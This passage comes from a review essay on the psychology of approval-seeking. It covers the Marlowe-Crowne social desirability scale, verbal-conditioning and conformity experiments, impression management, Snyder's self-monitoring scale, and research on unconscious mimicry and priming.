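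Crowne and Marlowe looked instead for behaviour that people approve of but rarely achieve. Someone who marks "I have never intensely disliked anyone" as true is probably flattering himself, as is someone who claims that he is always courteous to disagreeable people or has never been irked by people whose ideas differ from his own. Other items describe common faults, and the flattering answer is to deny them. These faults include liking to gossip at times, having taken advantage of someone, and having pretended to be ill to get out of something.

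Crowne and Marlowe began with 50 such statements and asked ten judges which answer college students would consider desirable. At least nine of the ten agreed on 47 statements. Ten more judges then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how maladjusted a person who gave the undesirable answers would seem. The new items averaged 2.8, close to neutral, while Edwards's averaged 3.9. Finally, Crowne and Marlowe gave the 47 items to 76 students and kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low scorers. The flattering answer is "true" for 18 items and "false" for 15, so a person who agreed with everything would score 18 out of 33.

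Scores were stable, correlating at 0.89 among 31 students who took the test twice, a month apart. They were also much less closely related to mental health than scores on Edwards's scale. Their correlation with a standard measure of anxiety was −0.25, compared with −0.75 for Edwards's scale.

Many psychologists regarded answers like these as an error to subtract from other test results. Crowne (1983) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he and Marlowe saw the answers as purposeful behaviour. In their view, people describe themselves in glowing terms to win the approval of others, so the number of improbable claims they make indirectly measures how much they need it. Inferring a motive from a pattern of answers was a large step, and Crowne acknowledged that they had to justify it by predicting what high scorers would do away from the questionnaire.

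In another *This Week's Citation Classic* column, from 1991, Crowne recalled thinking the statements were so extreme that few people could agree with them. Yet the 120 students in the original paper gave the flattering answer to 13.7 of the 33 items on average. The students may have embellished a great deal, but some of the statements are also more plausible than they look. One is about checking the safety of one's car before every long trip, which careful drivers do. The scale had therefore not entirely solved Edwards's problem, which became the main objection to scales of this type twenty years later.

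### Experiments on high and low scorers

Crowne and Marlowe's first experiments used verbal conditioning, a method behaviourists had developed in the 1950s. A participant says words or makes up sentences, and the experimenter gives a small sign of approval after every word of a certain class, without explaining why. If the participant then uses more words of that class, the approval has worked as a reward. Someone with a strong need for approval should show a larger increase.

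*Need for Approval and the Effects of Normative and Competitive Incentives* (Brown, 1973) describes a 1961 experiment by Crowne and Bonnie Strickland in which the experimenter nodded and murmured "mm hm" each time a participant said a plural noun. High scorers on the scale produced more plural nouns than low scorers did. The two groups did not differ in a control condition without nods or murmurs, so high scorers were not simply more inclined to use plurals. Marlowe found the same pattern in 1962 when the experimenter rewarded participants' favourable remarks about themselves.

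A third experiment, in 1964, is more informative about habit and tactic. Marlowe and three colleagues had participants watch an accomplice make up sentences. The experimenter approved whenever the accomplice used "I" or "we", but only in front of some participants. According to Brown, only high scorers who had seen the approval began using the two pronouns more. The experimenter had not rewarded them for anything, so they cannot have learned the response by trial and error during the session. Nor does imitation explain it, since high scorers who saw an unrewarded accomplice did not copy him. They seem to have noticed what the experimenter liked and supplied it. A long habit of watching for what pleases people could have helped them notice, but they had to work out the particular answer on the spot.

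In a 1961 experiment, Marlowe and Crowne also had students pack spools into a box, a long and dull task they could not leave. High scorers described the task more favourably afterwards and were readier to volunteer for a similar experiment. Barry's (1974) *Social desirability, evaluative feedback, and concept attainment*, a review of this research, attributes this to a wish to ingratiate themselves with the experimenter. The volunteering is better evidence of this than the praise, because it meant agreeing to give up another afternoon. But it does not show what they privately thought of the task. Some may have talked themselves into liking it, like the people in the classic experiment who were paid a dollar to call a boring task interesting.

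The conformity experiments adapted Solomon Asch's method, in which a participant hears a group unanimously give a wrong answer before giving her own. In their 1962 version, Strickland and Crowne simulated the group's answers, with no real group in the room. High scorers went along with the wrong answers more often than low scorers did. Crowne remembered one woman who had conformed almost completely and cheerfully explained in the interview afterwards, "That's teamwork, isn't it?" She evidently knew she had conformed and thought it was good. But we can't tell from her remark whether she expected to gain anything by it, since she might have learned years before that cooperative people agree with others.

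In all these experiments, the person whose approval was at stake was an experimenter, and participants could guess at least roughly what he hoped for. This is a weakness, because high scorers may be people who take the role of a good participant especially seriously. That would be a kind of approval-seeking, but a narrower kind than Crowne and Marlowe had in mind. Barry cites a 1968 study by Lanyon and Drotar in which high scorers would even cheat to please the experimenter if he pressed them to. Apparently, they wanted to please him more than they wanted to behave well, at least while he was in the room.

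### When the conditioning result did not recur

Other researchers could not reproduce the link between the scale and verbal conditioning. Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966), in *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, trained 19 male graduate students to act as experimenters for 60 women from a secretarial school. Each woman made up 80 sentences, beginning each with one of six pronouns. After the first 20, the experimenter said "good" whenever she chose "I" or "we". The women's scores on the Marlowe-Crowne scale were unrelated to how much their use of those pronouns increased. Charles Spielberger and two colleagues had also reported no relation in 1963.

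In a 1970 thesis, *Verbal operant conditioning as a function of need for social approval*, Lee tested 144 students and also found no systematic difference between high and low scorers. The experimenter said "good" or "fine" when students described hippies favourably or, in the other version, unfavourably. This approval led students to give more of the rewarded descriptions if they already held that opinion of hippies, but had no consistent effect if they held the opposite one. With very little at stake, a stranger's approval apparently encouraged students to say more of what they believed but did not get them to say what they did not believe, however much they wanted approval.

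The women in Rosenthal and colleagues' experiment did respond to approval, but how much depended on who gave it. The researchers had told some experimenters to expect conditioning and others not to expect it. Separately, they had made the effect seem either flattering or unflattering to the experimenter. Use of "I" and "we" rose by about three sentences in 20 with experimenters who both expected and wanted the effect, and with those who neither expected nor wanted it. With the others it rose by about one. Rosenthal and colleagues were surprised, and suggested that the instructions had complimented the successful experimenters and insulted the rest, who may then have said "good" without much conviction. The women rated the successful experimenters' voices as somewhat more expressive, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

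If the tone of one word matters this much, verbal conditioning is an unreliable way to compare people, and results could differ between laboratories for reasons unrelated to the participants. This weakens both the null results as evidence against an approval motive and the original positive results as evidence for it. High scorers in Rosenthal and colleagues' study did arrive earlier for the experiment, with a correlation of 0.40, as one would expect of people who want to make a good impression.

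### Whether people must notice the reward

The failures were part of a larger dispute about how approval works. Joel Greenspoon, who introduced the plural-noun procedure in the early 1950s, found that most of his participants could not describe the connection between what they said and what he murmured. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* summarizes his findings, saying that they could report neither the murmur nor the change in their own speech. Behaviourists took this to mean that approval strengthens whatever behaviour comes before it, whether or not the speaker notices. In the reward-learning formula, V rises after each reward without the speaker having to understand why.

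Several cognitive psychologists thought that Greenspoon had questioned his participants too loosely. Hineline (2013), writing from the behaviourist side in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, describes their most ingenious argument, the "correlated hypothesis", in which a participant follows a wrong rule that happens to produce the right words. Suppose a man says "diamonds", hears a murmur, and concludes that the experimenter wants jewels. He then says "rubies", "emeralds" and "pearls", and is rewarded each time. Asked afterwards, he will not mention plural nouns, so the experimenter will record him as unaware, even though he chose the later words because he expected them to please.

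More careful questioning tended to support the critics. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* describes an experiment with a new, objective test of awareness, designed to avoid the weaknesses of interviews. Only participants who had noticed the rule improved. More rewarded trials neither improved performance nor made more participants aware of the rule. A simple reward learner's behaviour should shift a little further with each reward, so this result is easier to explain if some people spot the rule and others never do.

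Averages can hide whether approval gently shaped everyone's speech or only some participants worked out the rule. An average rise of three sentences in 20 could come from every participant changing by three, or from a quarter of them changing by twelve while the rest did not change at all.

Spielberger and others who took the cognitive view added that participants had to want the approval as well as notice the rule. For example, among the 17% of Rosenthal and colleagues' participants who were clearly aware of the rule, a few mentioned deciding to go along with the experimenter's attempt to influence them, or deciding not to. *Commitment to social deprivation and verbal conditioning* reports that participants who had first been deprived of approval gave more of the rewarded responses. This fits either view, since hungry animals also work harder for food.

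Behaviourists replied with research in settings that did not look like a laboratory. In an experiment that Hineline describes, Richard Centers studied people who thought they were just in a waiting room. An accomplice chatted with them, at first paying polite attention to everything they said. In the next phase he nodded, agreed or repeated their words whenever they offered an opinion, gave information or asked a question. Finally he disagreed, disapproved or did not respond. Participants offered opinions and information more often when he approved and less often when he did not, but their questions showed no clear pattern. They did not know that anyone was trying to influence them, so they could not have been cooperating with an experimenter.

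This is better evidence than murmured responses to lists of nouns, since most approval in real life comes in conversation. But people have ordinary reasons to say more to someone who agrees with them. They may enjoy the conversation or think the stranger is interested in their views. Either would lead them to give more opinions without any automatic strengthening. The results for questions may have differed because people who ask a question want an answer rather than a nod.

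Questions asked at the end of a session also cannot establish whether awareness or conditioning came first. Page (1969), writing about similar experiments on attitudes, pointed out that researchers still needed evidence of this order. If a participant's speech changed before she noticed the rule, she may have worked it out by observing her own behaviour. Page suspected that noticing the rule leads participants to guess the purpose of the experiment and then cooperate by producing the result the experimenter wants.

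This dispute over murmurs and plural nouns bears on whether approval-seeking is a habit or a tactic. If approval changes what people say without their noticing, reward alone can turn someone into a flatterer, even if they do not expect flattery to bring them anything. If approval works only on people who notice the connection and want the reward, their behaviour depends on what they expect, so in this experiment it is a tactic, even though the reward is only a murmur. Wanting the reward matters more here than noticing the connection, because a habit persists even when the person no longer cares about the result.

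The laboratory evidence favours the cognitive side on the narrow question of whether people learn arbitrary word classes without noticing anything. It is much less informative about how approval works over a lifetime. A stranger's murmurs over part of an hour are a weak reward compared with years of smiles from parents and teachers, and "words that happen to be plural" is an odd category to learn. Outside the laboratory, approval usually follows acts that people already recognize as a type, such as thanking or agreeing. Hineline also notes, with some irritation, that cognitive psychologists later accepted much unconscious processing without acknowledging that this weakened their earlier objections to the behaviourists.

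In Rosenthal and colleagues' study, women with a strong need for approval were less likely to report having noticed the rule (r = −0.30). The researchers thought that these women may have realized that a well-mannered participant does not see through the experiment, and denied noticing the rule in order to please. A 1964 study of children by Epstein, which Brown reviews, showed the opposite pattern. Children with a high need for approval became more aware of the rule, and responded more, when the word "good" followed hostile verbs than when it followed neutral ones. Brown suggests that these children worry about hostility and so notice at once when an adult approves of it. Children also probably have less idea than adults of what a psychologist would prefer them not to notice.

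### Winning approval or avoiding disapproval

People who score high on need for approval often do not seek out praise, although the name suggests they would. Barry cites a 1967 experiment by Efran and Boylin in which high scorers, given a choice of roles in a group discussion, more often chose a less prominent one, where others were less likely to judge them but also less likely to admire them. In a dart-throwing game, high scorers tended to stand at a medium distance from the target. Brown explains that standing very close invites ridicule and standing far away looks like boasting. High scorers in psychotherapy tended to leave early, apparently because the therapist expected them to reveal unflattering things about themselves.

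Children behaved similarly in a study by Virginia Crandall and her colleagues, who gave them a version of the scale and observed their free play at a day camp. Girls with high scores joined in less with other children, and withdrew instead of answering back when others attacked them. Boys with high scores did fewer things that would win adults' recognition and gave up sooner at difficult activities. They also expected to do worse at intellectual, physical, artistic and manual tasks. Brown concludes that people with high scores are mainly trying to avoid disapproval, and do so by staying close to what everyone else does.

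Barry reports that Jacobson and Ford went further in 1966, arguing that the scale measures only defensiveness. They reasoned that people looking for ways to please should be more sensitive than others to subtle social cues, and high scorers were not. In a study by Ford and Hersen the following year, high scorers blamed themselves less after a personal failure than other people did. Crowne and Marlowe had already added self-protection to the original idea in their 1964 book *The Approval Motive*, and by 1991 Crowne was describing the style that the scale measures as "very self-protective and defensive".

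Other results show that high scorers respond to approval itself. In a 1965 experiment by Strickland on a motor task, they improved more than anyone else when the experimenter was encouraging, and did worst of all when he was critical. They also volunteered more often for psychology experiments, especially when they expected to do well. A person who only feared disapproval could have avoided the risk by not volunteering.

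Barry tried to settle the matter with 72 students, half with very high scores and half with very low ones, who solved puzzles about coloured shapes. Some heard "right" after correct answers, some heard "wrong" after mistakes, and the rest saw only lights. Barry reasoned that people who seek approval should answer faster when they can earn a "right", and that people who avoid disapproval should hesitate when they risk a "wrong". Neither effect appeared reliably. High scorers solved the puzzles less efficiently when they heard "right" than when they saw only lights, and Barry suggested that the praise had distracted them. Barry also acknowledged that response time was a doubtful measure, because a person eager for praise might instead slow down to make sure of getting it.

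The desire for approval and the fear of disapproval may be impossible to separate in most of these experiments. An experimenter who says "mm hm" after plural nouns is silent after everything else, and a nervous participant could easily hear the silence as criticism. But the cautious choices of role, the middling dart throws and the early departures from therapy are hard to explain as attempts to win admiration. High scorers seem to be mostly avoiding disapproval, though they also respond somewhat to praise.

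A habit of agreeing to avoid disapproval can last for years after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a junior employee once received a sharp reply for disagreeing with a manager, and has agreed ever since. Each meeting that passes without trouble seems to confirm that agreeing is safe. If the manager has since become tolerant, the employee will not find out, because she never disagrees. Someone who flatters to win praise is more likely to learn that it no longer works, because the praise stops. An observer who saw only that the employee always agreed with powerful people might well think she was agreeing as a deliberate tactic.

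### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

Describing high scorers in terms of "approval" or "defensiveness" leaves open whether they believe what they say about themselves. The Canadian psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued in 1984 that socially desirable responding has two components, which older scales had mixed together. Impression management here means a favourable self-description meant for other people, while self-deceptive enhancement means one that the person believes. His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 items for each. *Impression management in daily life* (Uziel and Schmidt-Barad, 2023) quotes "I never swear" as an example of impression management and "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right" as an example of self-deceptive enhancement.

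People could be honestly mistaken about some items more easily than others. They know whether they swear, so someone who does and denies it is probably lying. But people don't usually track how often their first impressions are right, and it is easy to remember the correct ones and forget the rest. Self-deceptive enhancement also tends to involve confidence and ability, whereas impression management is more about good conduct.

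Uziel and Schmidt-Barad summarize the traditional view of impression management as a "habitual and conscious tendency" to present oneself too favorably. A habit can be conscious, so this description leaves open whether a high scorer would stop giving respectable answers if they could no longer benefit her. It does rule out that she believes all of them.

In an experiment published in 1989, Paulhus, Peter Graf and Mark Van Selst had people describe themselves while a second task took up some of their attention. The distraction made their self-descriptions more positive. If a favourable self-description required careful construction, it should have made them more modest. Paulhus called the underlying pattern "automatic egotism", in which people start from a flattering view of themselves and need attention to tone it down for the occasion.

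Beer, Chester and Hughes (2013), in *Social Threat and Cognitive Load Magnify Self-Enhancement and Attenuate Self-Deprecation*, found a similar effect of mental load, and found that a social threat also makes people rate themselves more favourably. Together the two studies are good evidence that praising oneself takes little effort. However, low effort is only one of the four features of automatic behaviour, and the studies provide little evidence about the other three, so they do not prove that self-praise is a habit.

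This fits poorly with the idea that people constantly calculate how they present themselves. In the Princeton conversations, partners came to like people less when they tried to seem competent, so anyone who wants to be liked has good reason to be modest. If modesty disappears when attention runs short, then people produce it at least partly on purpose, for their audience. The cadets who played down their strengths in front of superiors may have been holding back a more boastful default.

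The effect of mental load also depends on the impression a person is trying to give. In *The influence of cognitive load on self-presentation* (Pontari and Schlenker, 2000), extraverts and introverts presented themselves in an interview either as they were or as the opposite type. Extra load can hinder a difficult performance by using up the attention it needs, but Pontari and Schlenker found that it may sometimes improve one by keeping people from dwelling on their shortcomings. So if self-presentation holds up during a distracting task, a researcher cannot conclude that it was effortless, because the distraction may have helped an anxious person by interrupting such thoughts.

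### Whether high scorers are faking

Psychologists went on using scales of this kind to detect dishonest answers. They might exclude people with high scores, or adjust their other results statistically. Crowne objected that such researchers were chasing "a chimera", since nobody can strip away how people evaluate themselves and find the real person underneath. Other critics objected more simply that many high scorers were telling the truth.

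Someone who claims never to swear would get the same points on these scales whether or not the claim is true. By 2023, a good deal of evidence suggested that high scorers were not exaggerating their virtues. If they were, their self-descriptions should match their acquaintances' descriptions of them less closely than other people's do, but Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite several studies that found no such difference. People who know high scorers well tend to describe them as reliable and trustworthy. High scores also go with conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, with getting and staying married, and with lower rates of drug abuse and alcoholism.

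Favourable reports from acquaintances are the weaker evidence here, because a skilful approval-seeker would have a good reputation whether or not their character was good. It is harder to keep a marriage stable or avoid alcoholism by managing impressions alone, although caring about what others think might help with both.

Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, analysed the answers of 260 people who completed an extraversion questionnaire both honestly and with instructions to fake. The researchers used machine learning to test whether the changes in a person's answers revealed their impression-management score. High and low scorers faked in much the same way, except that one of the two algorithms detected some difference when people faked high extraversion. But since the experimenters told everyone to fake,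 the study could not show who would have done so unprompted, which is what the scales were supposed to measure.

Scores on the scales are consistent and predict behaviour, so if the scales do not measure faking, they must measure something else. Uziel proposes that high scorers control themselves more when others are present, in order to fit in. In the 2023 study, Uziel and Schmidt-Barad tested this in daily life with 154 students, 125 of them women. The students first filled in Paulhus's inventory and some other questionnaires. Then, three times a day for ten days, they received a text message asking whether they were alone or with other people, and how well two statements described them at that moment. One statement was about being good at resisting temptation, and the other was about not being easily discouraged. The students answered over 92% of the messages, giving 4,264 reports.

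Leaving aside a slight upward drift over the ten days, the results amount to this equation:

S = 3.44 + 0.16I + 0.07C + 0.06IC

S is self-control as the students rated it, from 1 to 5. I is a student's impression-management score relative to the average, and C is 1 when the student is with others and 0 when alone. The last term is the one that matters for Uziel's theory, because it lets the effect of company vary with the impression-management score. Students who scored one standard deviation above the average reported 0.11 points more self-control with others than alone. For students one standard deviation below the average, the difference was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

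The effect is in the predicted direction but very small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale even for high scorers. It was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.02). Uziel and Schmidt-Barad also tested self-deceptive enhancement, general self-control and agreeableness, found no comparable effect for any of them, and concluded that responsiveness to company is unique to impression management. That conclusion is too strong. The interaction was 0.06 for impression management, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.10, and 0.02 for agreeableness, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.11. These intervals overlap so much that the two traits may not differ in this respect.

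A more basic problem is that students rated their own self-control. The study was meant to show that a questionnaire long suspected of measuring flattering self-descriptions measures something real, but it relied on another self-description as evidence. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad reply that the reports were anonymous, that students made them in familiar surroundings, and that earlier laboratory experiments had found the same pattern in behaviour. They could add that a constant tendency to exaggerate would raise a student's ratings equally in company and alone, and so could not produce the interaction. But the tendency may vary, since a student who fills in a questionnaire on her phone with friends beside her might feel more need to think of herself as self-controlled than she does in an empty room. Time alone also differs from time in company in other ways, including the temptations present.

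Even if the result is accurate, it shows only an audience effect, a change in behaviour that depends on who is present. Friends' presence may trigger restraint that a student learned at family meals, or she may restrain herself because she wants them to think well of her. The study did not vary what she could gain from their good opinion, so it cannot distinguish these two explanations.

An effect of this kind also conflicts with some of the flattering answers on the older Marlowe-Crowne scale, such as that one's table manners are as good at home as in a restaurant, or that one is a good listener whoever is talking. Both answers imply that one behaves the same whoever is present. If the people who give them also change their behaviour most in company, at least some of their answers are untrue, even if they are as courteous and reliable as their friends say.

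## Self-monitoring and unnoticed mimicry

People with high scores on the Marlowe-Crowne scale claim to behave the same way in any company. In 1974 the American psychologist Mark Snyder published a questionnaire to identify people who say the opposite about themselves. He called the trait self-monitoring. UBC Sauder's *Self-Monitoring Scale (SM)* quotes his definition: "self-observation and self-control guided by situational cues to social appropriateness". In later experiments, people who adapt most to their company also seemed to copy another person's small gestures, and to do so more when being liked by that person would be useful, yet afterwards they didn't know they had done it.

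### Snyder's scale

The questionnaire has 25 true-or-false statements. Answering "false" to "I find it hard to imitate the behavior of other people" or "My behavior is usually an expression of my true inner feelings, attitudes, and beliefs" raises a person's self-monitoring score. W. W. Norton's *The Single-Trait Approach* gives the example of a person who drinks beer at a party and is studious in a research seminar because each setting calls for it, and who may privately be different from both. High self-monitors change in this way between settings, and their outward behavior differs from their inner selves, while low self-monitors are much the same everywhere.

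In *Self-monitoring of expressive behavior* (1974), Snyder reported four studies that compared people's self-descriptions on the scale with ratings by their peers, membership of groups that should differ on the trait, control over emotional expression in the face and voice, and attention to information about how others behave.

People who score low on self-monitoring may still want approval. In *The Goal of Low Self-Monitors*, Freidus (2010) expected low scorers to choose sincerity, or at least the appearance of it, but they chose to conform to another participant's attitudes. Freidus suggests separating the ability to manage impressions from the motivation to do so. A person may want to please as much as anyone else and still truthfully answer that she finds it hard to imitate people.

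### Gaining status and avoiding rejection

Other psychologists soon doubted that the scale measured a single trait. For their 1984 *Revision of the Self-Monitoring Scale*, Richard Lennox and Raymond Wolfe wrote separate sets of items for five components of Snyder's theory and found that four of them correlated positively with social anxiety. This conflicted with Snyder's claim that high self-monitors are socially skilled. Lennox and Wolfe kept only 13 items, which measured sensitivity to other people's expressions and the ability to modify one's own behaviour, and moved concern for appropriateness to a separate scale.

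In *Self-monitoring* (2000), Steven Gangestad and Snyder responded to the controversy by examining what the scale predicts. They kept the single trait because one dimension, which the scale measures directly, was related to a wide range of behaviour, with important exceptions. But they relied less on the concern for appropriateness that was central to the 1974 definition, and gave more weight to the pursuit of status.

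Wilmot, in *Self-Monitoring Scale*, argues that the idea of a single self-monitoring trait should also be dropped, because the scale mixes acquisitive self-monitoring, which aims to gain rewards such as status, with protective self-monitoring, which aims to avoid losses such as rejection. "I would probably make a good actor" is an acquisitive item, and "I'm not always the person I appear to be" is a protective one. Two employees who laugh at a director's joke might therefore get the same total score, although one hopes the director will remember her and the other fears he will notice if she doesn't laugh.

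High scorers on the full scale tend to do better at work, for example in winning promotions and emerging as leaders. When Wilmot and two colleagues combined the existing studies, the acquisitive items accounted for all of this advantage. The protective items were unrelated or negatively related to success at work, and were associated with lower emotional stability. Wilmot also considers acquisitive self-monitoring virtually the same as a broad personality trait that combines extraversion and openness. If that is right, high scorers may win promotions mainly because they are outgoing rather than because they fit their behaviour to each audience.

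### The chameleon experiment

Research on unnoticed mimicry goes back to 1964, when the psychiatrist Albert Scheflen observed that people's postures in conversation convey liking and understanding. Later observers reported that people who get on well share postures, but they had no control group to show that this happens more often than by chance. *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) tested for mimicry in a controlled experiment. Students in New York took turns with a stranger describing magazine photographs, supposedly to help develop a psychological test. After about ten minutes, a second stranger took the first one's place. Both strangers were confederates of the experimenters. One rubbed their face throughout the conversation and the other shook a foot. Only one of them smiled. The camera filmed only the student, so the judges who counted gestures could not tell which confederate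 was in the room.

The 35 participants rubbed their faces more often with the face-rubber than with the foot-shaker. They also shook their feet more often with the foot-shaker, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Chartrand and Bargh concluded that seeing an action makes people more likely to perform it, and that this happens passively, without any wish to be liked. They noted as evidence that participants copied even the unsmiling confederate. Participants made that confederate's gesture 0.56 times a minute when with him or her and 0.40 times a minute when with the other.

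Over ten minutes, that is a difference of fewer than two gestures. The two judges agreed only moderately, with correlations averaging 0.50 for face-rubbing and 0.68 for foot-shaking. They did not know which gesture to expect, so their errors more likely hid an effect than created one. But the sample was small and several results were close to the threshold of significance, so the experiment is better evidence that people copy gestures than of how much they copy them.

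### Copying the people who matter

Copying does not seem to be entirely passive, because some people copy a gesture more or less depending on who they believe is making it. In *Self-Monitoring Without Awareness* (2003), Clara Cheng and Tanya Chartrand varied what participants believed about a confederate while keeping her gesture the same. In the first study she shook her foot, and high self-monitors copied her more when they believed she was a fellow undergraduate than when they believed she was not a peer (for example, a high school student). In the second study she touched her face, and high self-monitors copied her more when they believed she was their superior. Low self-monitors copied her about equally whatever they believed.

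Cheng and Chartrand described mimicry as a strategy that high self-monitors use unconsciously to get along with people. Their study's design resembles that of the 1965 experiment in which participants agreed more with a supervisor who was still open to influence. In both studies, the other person behaved the same way in every condition, and only the information participants had differed. Low self-monitors also copied people but did not discriminate between them. Their mimicry looks like the passive response that Chartrand and Bargh described, or like a crude habit.

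A third study, Estow, Jamieson and Yates's *Self-monitoring and mimicry of positive and negative social behaviors*, showed participants silent seven-second videos of people laughing, yawning, frowning or looking neutral. Participants with higher self-monitoring scores copied more, and participants in general copied frowns less than laughs or yawns. Negative expressions tend to attract more attention, so if people simply copied whatever they noticed, they should have copied frowns more. Estow and colleagues inferred that mimicry serves to build rapport, which frowning at someone would damage. People who rated themselves as good at modifying their behaviour also copied more laughs, which suggests some strategic control.

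Jessica Lakin and Chartrand directly manipulated people's wish to be liked in *Using nonconscious behavioral mimicry to create affiliation and rapport* (2003). In the first experiment, participants mimicked more when they had a goal to get on well with someone. *Where is the love?*, a 2009 review by van Baaren, Janssen and colleagues, reports that this happened both when experimenters told participants to get along with the other person and when experimenters flashed words such as "friend", "partner" and "team" too briefly for participants to notice. In the second experiment, people who had tried and failed to get on with someone mimicked more in their next interaction than people who had not failed.

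This second result weakens Chartrand and Bargh's argument from the unsmiling confederate. They assumed that few people would want to befriend someone so cold. But if a rebuff makes people try harder to be liked, that may be why participants copied the confederate.

*When the Wolf Wears Sheep's Clothing* concludes that a self-centred desire to be liked also influences mimicry. It looks at narcissists, who want other people to like them but don't much like other people, and who are particularly keen on high-status allies.

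### An unconscious goal or a learned response

In these experiments, mimicry varies with its social usefulness, as a tactic would, yet people do not report intending it. One explanation is that they have a goal of being liked, which is active without their knowing it and increases mimicry when mimicry would help. The mimicry would then depend on its expected benefit, although the person could not report that expectation.

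Reward learning offers another explanation, since people respond well to being copied. In the studies that van Baaren and colleagues review, participants liked a confederate more when she copied them, and were more likely to help an experimenter pick up dropped pens if the experimenter had been copying them. Bretter (2023) also found that mimicry improved evaluations, apparently because people saw the mimic as more similar to themselves. Someone who copies her classmates and teachers will on average get warmer reactions from them. After years of this, the presence of a peer or a superior may be enough to make her copy more, whether or not she wants anything from that person.

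If copying amounts to one or two extra gestures in a conversation, its effect on the other person's warmth must be hard to detect among everything else that affects it, which is a problem for this explanation. People could more plausibly learn something broader, such as watching important people closely and matching their pace and mood, and the foot-shaking would be a by-product.

Attention alone might explain the results, since people may watch peers and superiors more and therefore copy more of what they see. Chartrand and Bargh found that people who habitually take others' perspectives copy more, which fits this idea. The frowns fit it less well, and so does an experiment by Lucy Johnston that van Baaren and colleagues describe. Participants in an ice-cream tasting ate more or less according to how much a confederate ate, but not when she was obese or had a facial scar. A scar attracts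 attention, so if attention alone drove copying, participants should still have copied the scarred confederate, unless they looked away out of politeness.

Devaluation, which here means making the partner's approval less valuable, would separate a goal from a learned response better than any of these comparisons. An experimenter could let the copying begin, then reveal that the partner is an actor reading from a script, and see whether the copying falls at once. The experimenter could also introduce a partner known to dislike people who copy her. Someone who copies in order to be liked should copy her less from the start, whereas copying that is a learned response should take time to change.

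Nobody in this group of studies ran such a test, but the experiments with videos come close. Estow and colleagues' participants copied people in recordings, who could not like them back, and copied the friendlier expressions more. Van Baaren and colleagues summarize another study in which participants watched recorded actors touch their hair or play with a pen. The more negative the participants' attitudes to Moroccans relative to Dutch people, the less they copied the Moroccan actor relative to the Dutch one. Mimicry that continues when the mimic can gain nothing from it looks much more like a response to a cue than like a tactic. Recordings may trigger an unconscious goal just as people do, but then the goal responds to cues as a habit does, and it is hard to see what calling it a goal would add.

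The increase in mimicry after failure is evidence against the simplest form of reward learning, in which an unrewarded attempt lowers the value of trying again. On that account, people who have just failed to make friends should make less effort with the next person, but Lakin and Chartrand found that they mimicked more. In an experiment by Uldall and colleagues, students also copied a stranger more after false feedback that their personality was extremely unusual at their university. These students had lost no reward in the session and had only received information that presumably made them want to belong. A defender of learning can reasonably reply that people have often been left out before and have learned that being agreeable helps, so feeling left out is itself a cue. But then the learned response depends on a person's own sense of how she stands with others, which makes it far from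 a reflex.

One weakness of goal-based explanations of mimicry is that they can fit almost any result. In *Impression or expression?*, Roberts, Bennett and Hayes (2016) had 37 people unscramble sentences about friendly or hostile behaviour, then move an arm from side to side while watching someone whose arm moved in a curve. They measured how far each person's movements drifted towards the curve. Hostile sentences led to more drift than friendly ones, but only among high self-monitors. Earlier studies had found more mimicry after friendly words, which were thought to activate a goal to affiliate. Roberts and colleagues suggest that hostile words threaten people's existing goal to affiliate, so people copy more to restore harmony. If both friendliness and hostility can increase mimicry, the theory needs to specify in advance when each will do so.

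### What participants noticed

Chartrand and Bargh checked participants' awareness with a funnelled interview, which moves from general to specific questions. The experimenter asked participants whether they suspected that the other people were confederates, whether they had noticed any mannerisms, and what they thought the study was about. One participant suspected a confederate, and nobody guessed the hypothesis.

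An interview at the end of an experiment is a weak test of what someone noticed half an hour earlier. A participant may have noticed her own foot moving and forgotten it, since she had no reason to think it mattered. She may also keep a suspicion to herself out of politeness, as some of the women in Rosenthal and colleagues' conditioning study may have done.

The interviews show at best that participants were unaware of the gesture, which is poor evidence that their goal was unconscious. A student who meets a friendly fellow undergraduate may know perfectly well that she wants to be liked and not notice what her foot is doing. It is common in skilled behaviour to pursue a conscious goal without noticing the means. In Lakin and Chartrand's experiment, the participants who followed an instruction to get along obviously knew their goal.

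Emanuel's doctoral thesis, *Nonconscious behavioural mimicry* (2012), tested whether mimicry has two of the four features of automatic behaviour, lack of awareness and low effort. The first experiments found no mimicry, and Emanuel suspected that the recorded gestures had been too obvious. Later experiments presented the gestures differently and did find mimicry, though the last found it only when participants were unaware of the gestures. Two experiments on whether people still mimic during a demanding second task were inconclusive. The results support the view that mimicry happens unnoticed, but also suggest that people stop once they notice, perhaps because deliberate copying feels rude. If people do stop when they notice, they can control mimicry, so it is not fully automatic.

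People who concentrate on making a good impression may copy others less. PsyPost's *Shyness linked to reduced behavioral mimicry during conversation via heightened self-focused attention* reports a study of Zoom conversations in which 42% of participants copied the experimenter at least once. Shyer participants tended to focus more on themselves, and participants who did so copied less. One of the statements measuring self-focus was "I was focusing on the impression I was making on the other person". This is a correlation, and the questionnaire also covered bodily sensations, but one would expect the opposite result if mimicry were a deliberate tactic. It also suggests that protective self-monitors, who worry about rejection, might copy less than acquisitive ones. Cheng and Chartrand could not have seen such a difference, because they used the total score and divided participants into high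 and low scorers, a division that Wilmot considers indefensible for a trait that varies by degree.

### Failed replications of unconscious priming

The idea of unconscious goals owed much of its credibility to priming experiments, in which words or images that people hardly notice influence what they do next. Chartrand and Bargh cite a 1996 study by Bargh and two colleagues in which participants unscrambled sentences containing rude, polite or neutral words, then had to decide whether to interrupt a conversation. Of those given rude words, 67% interrupted, compared with 38% of those given neutral words and 16% of those given polite words. In another of the study's experiments, participants who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly down the corridor.

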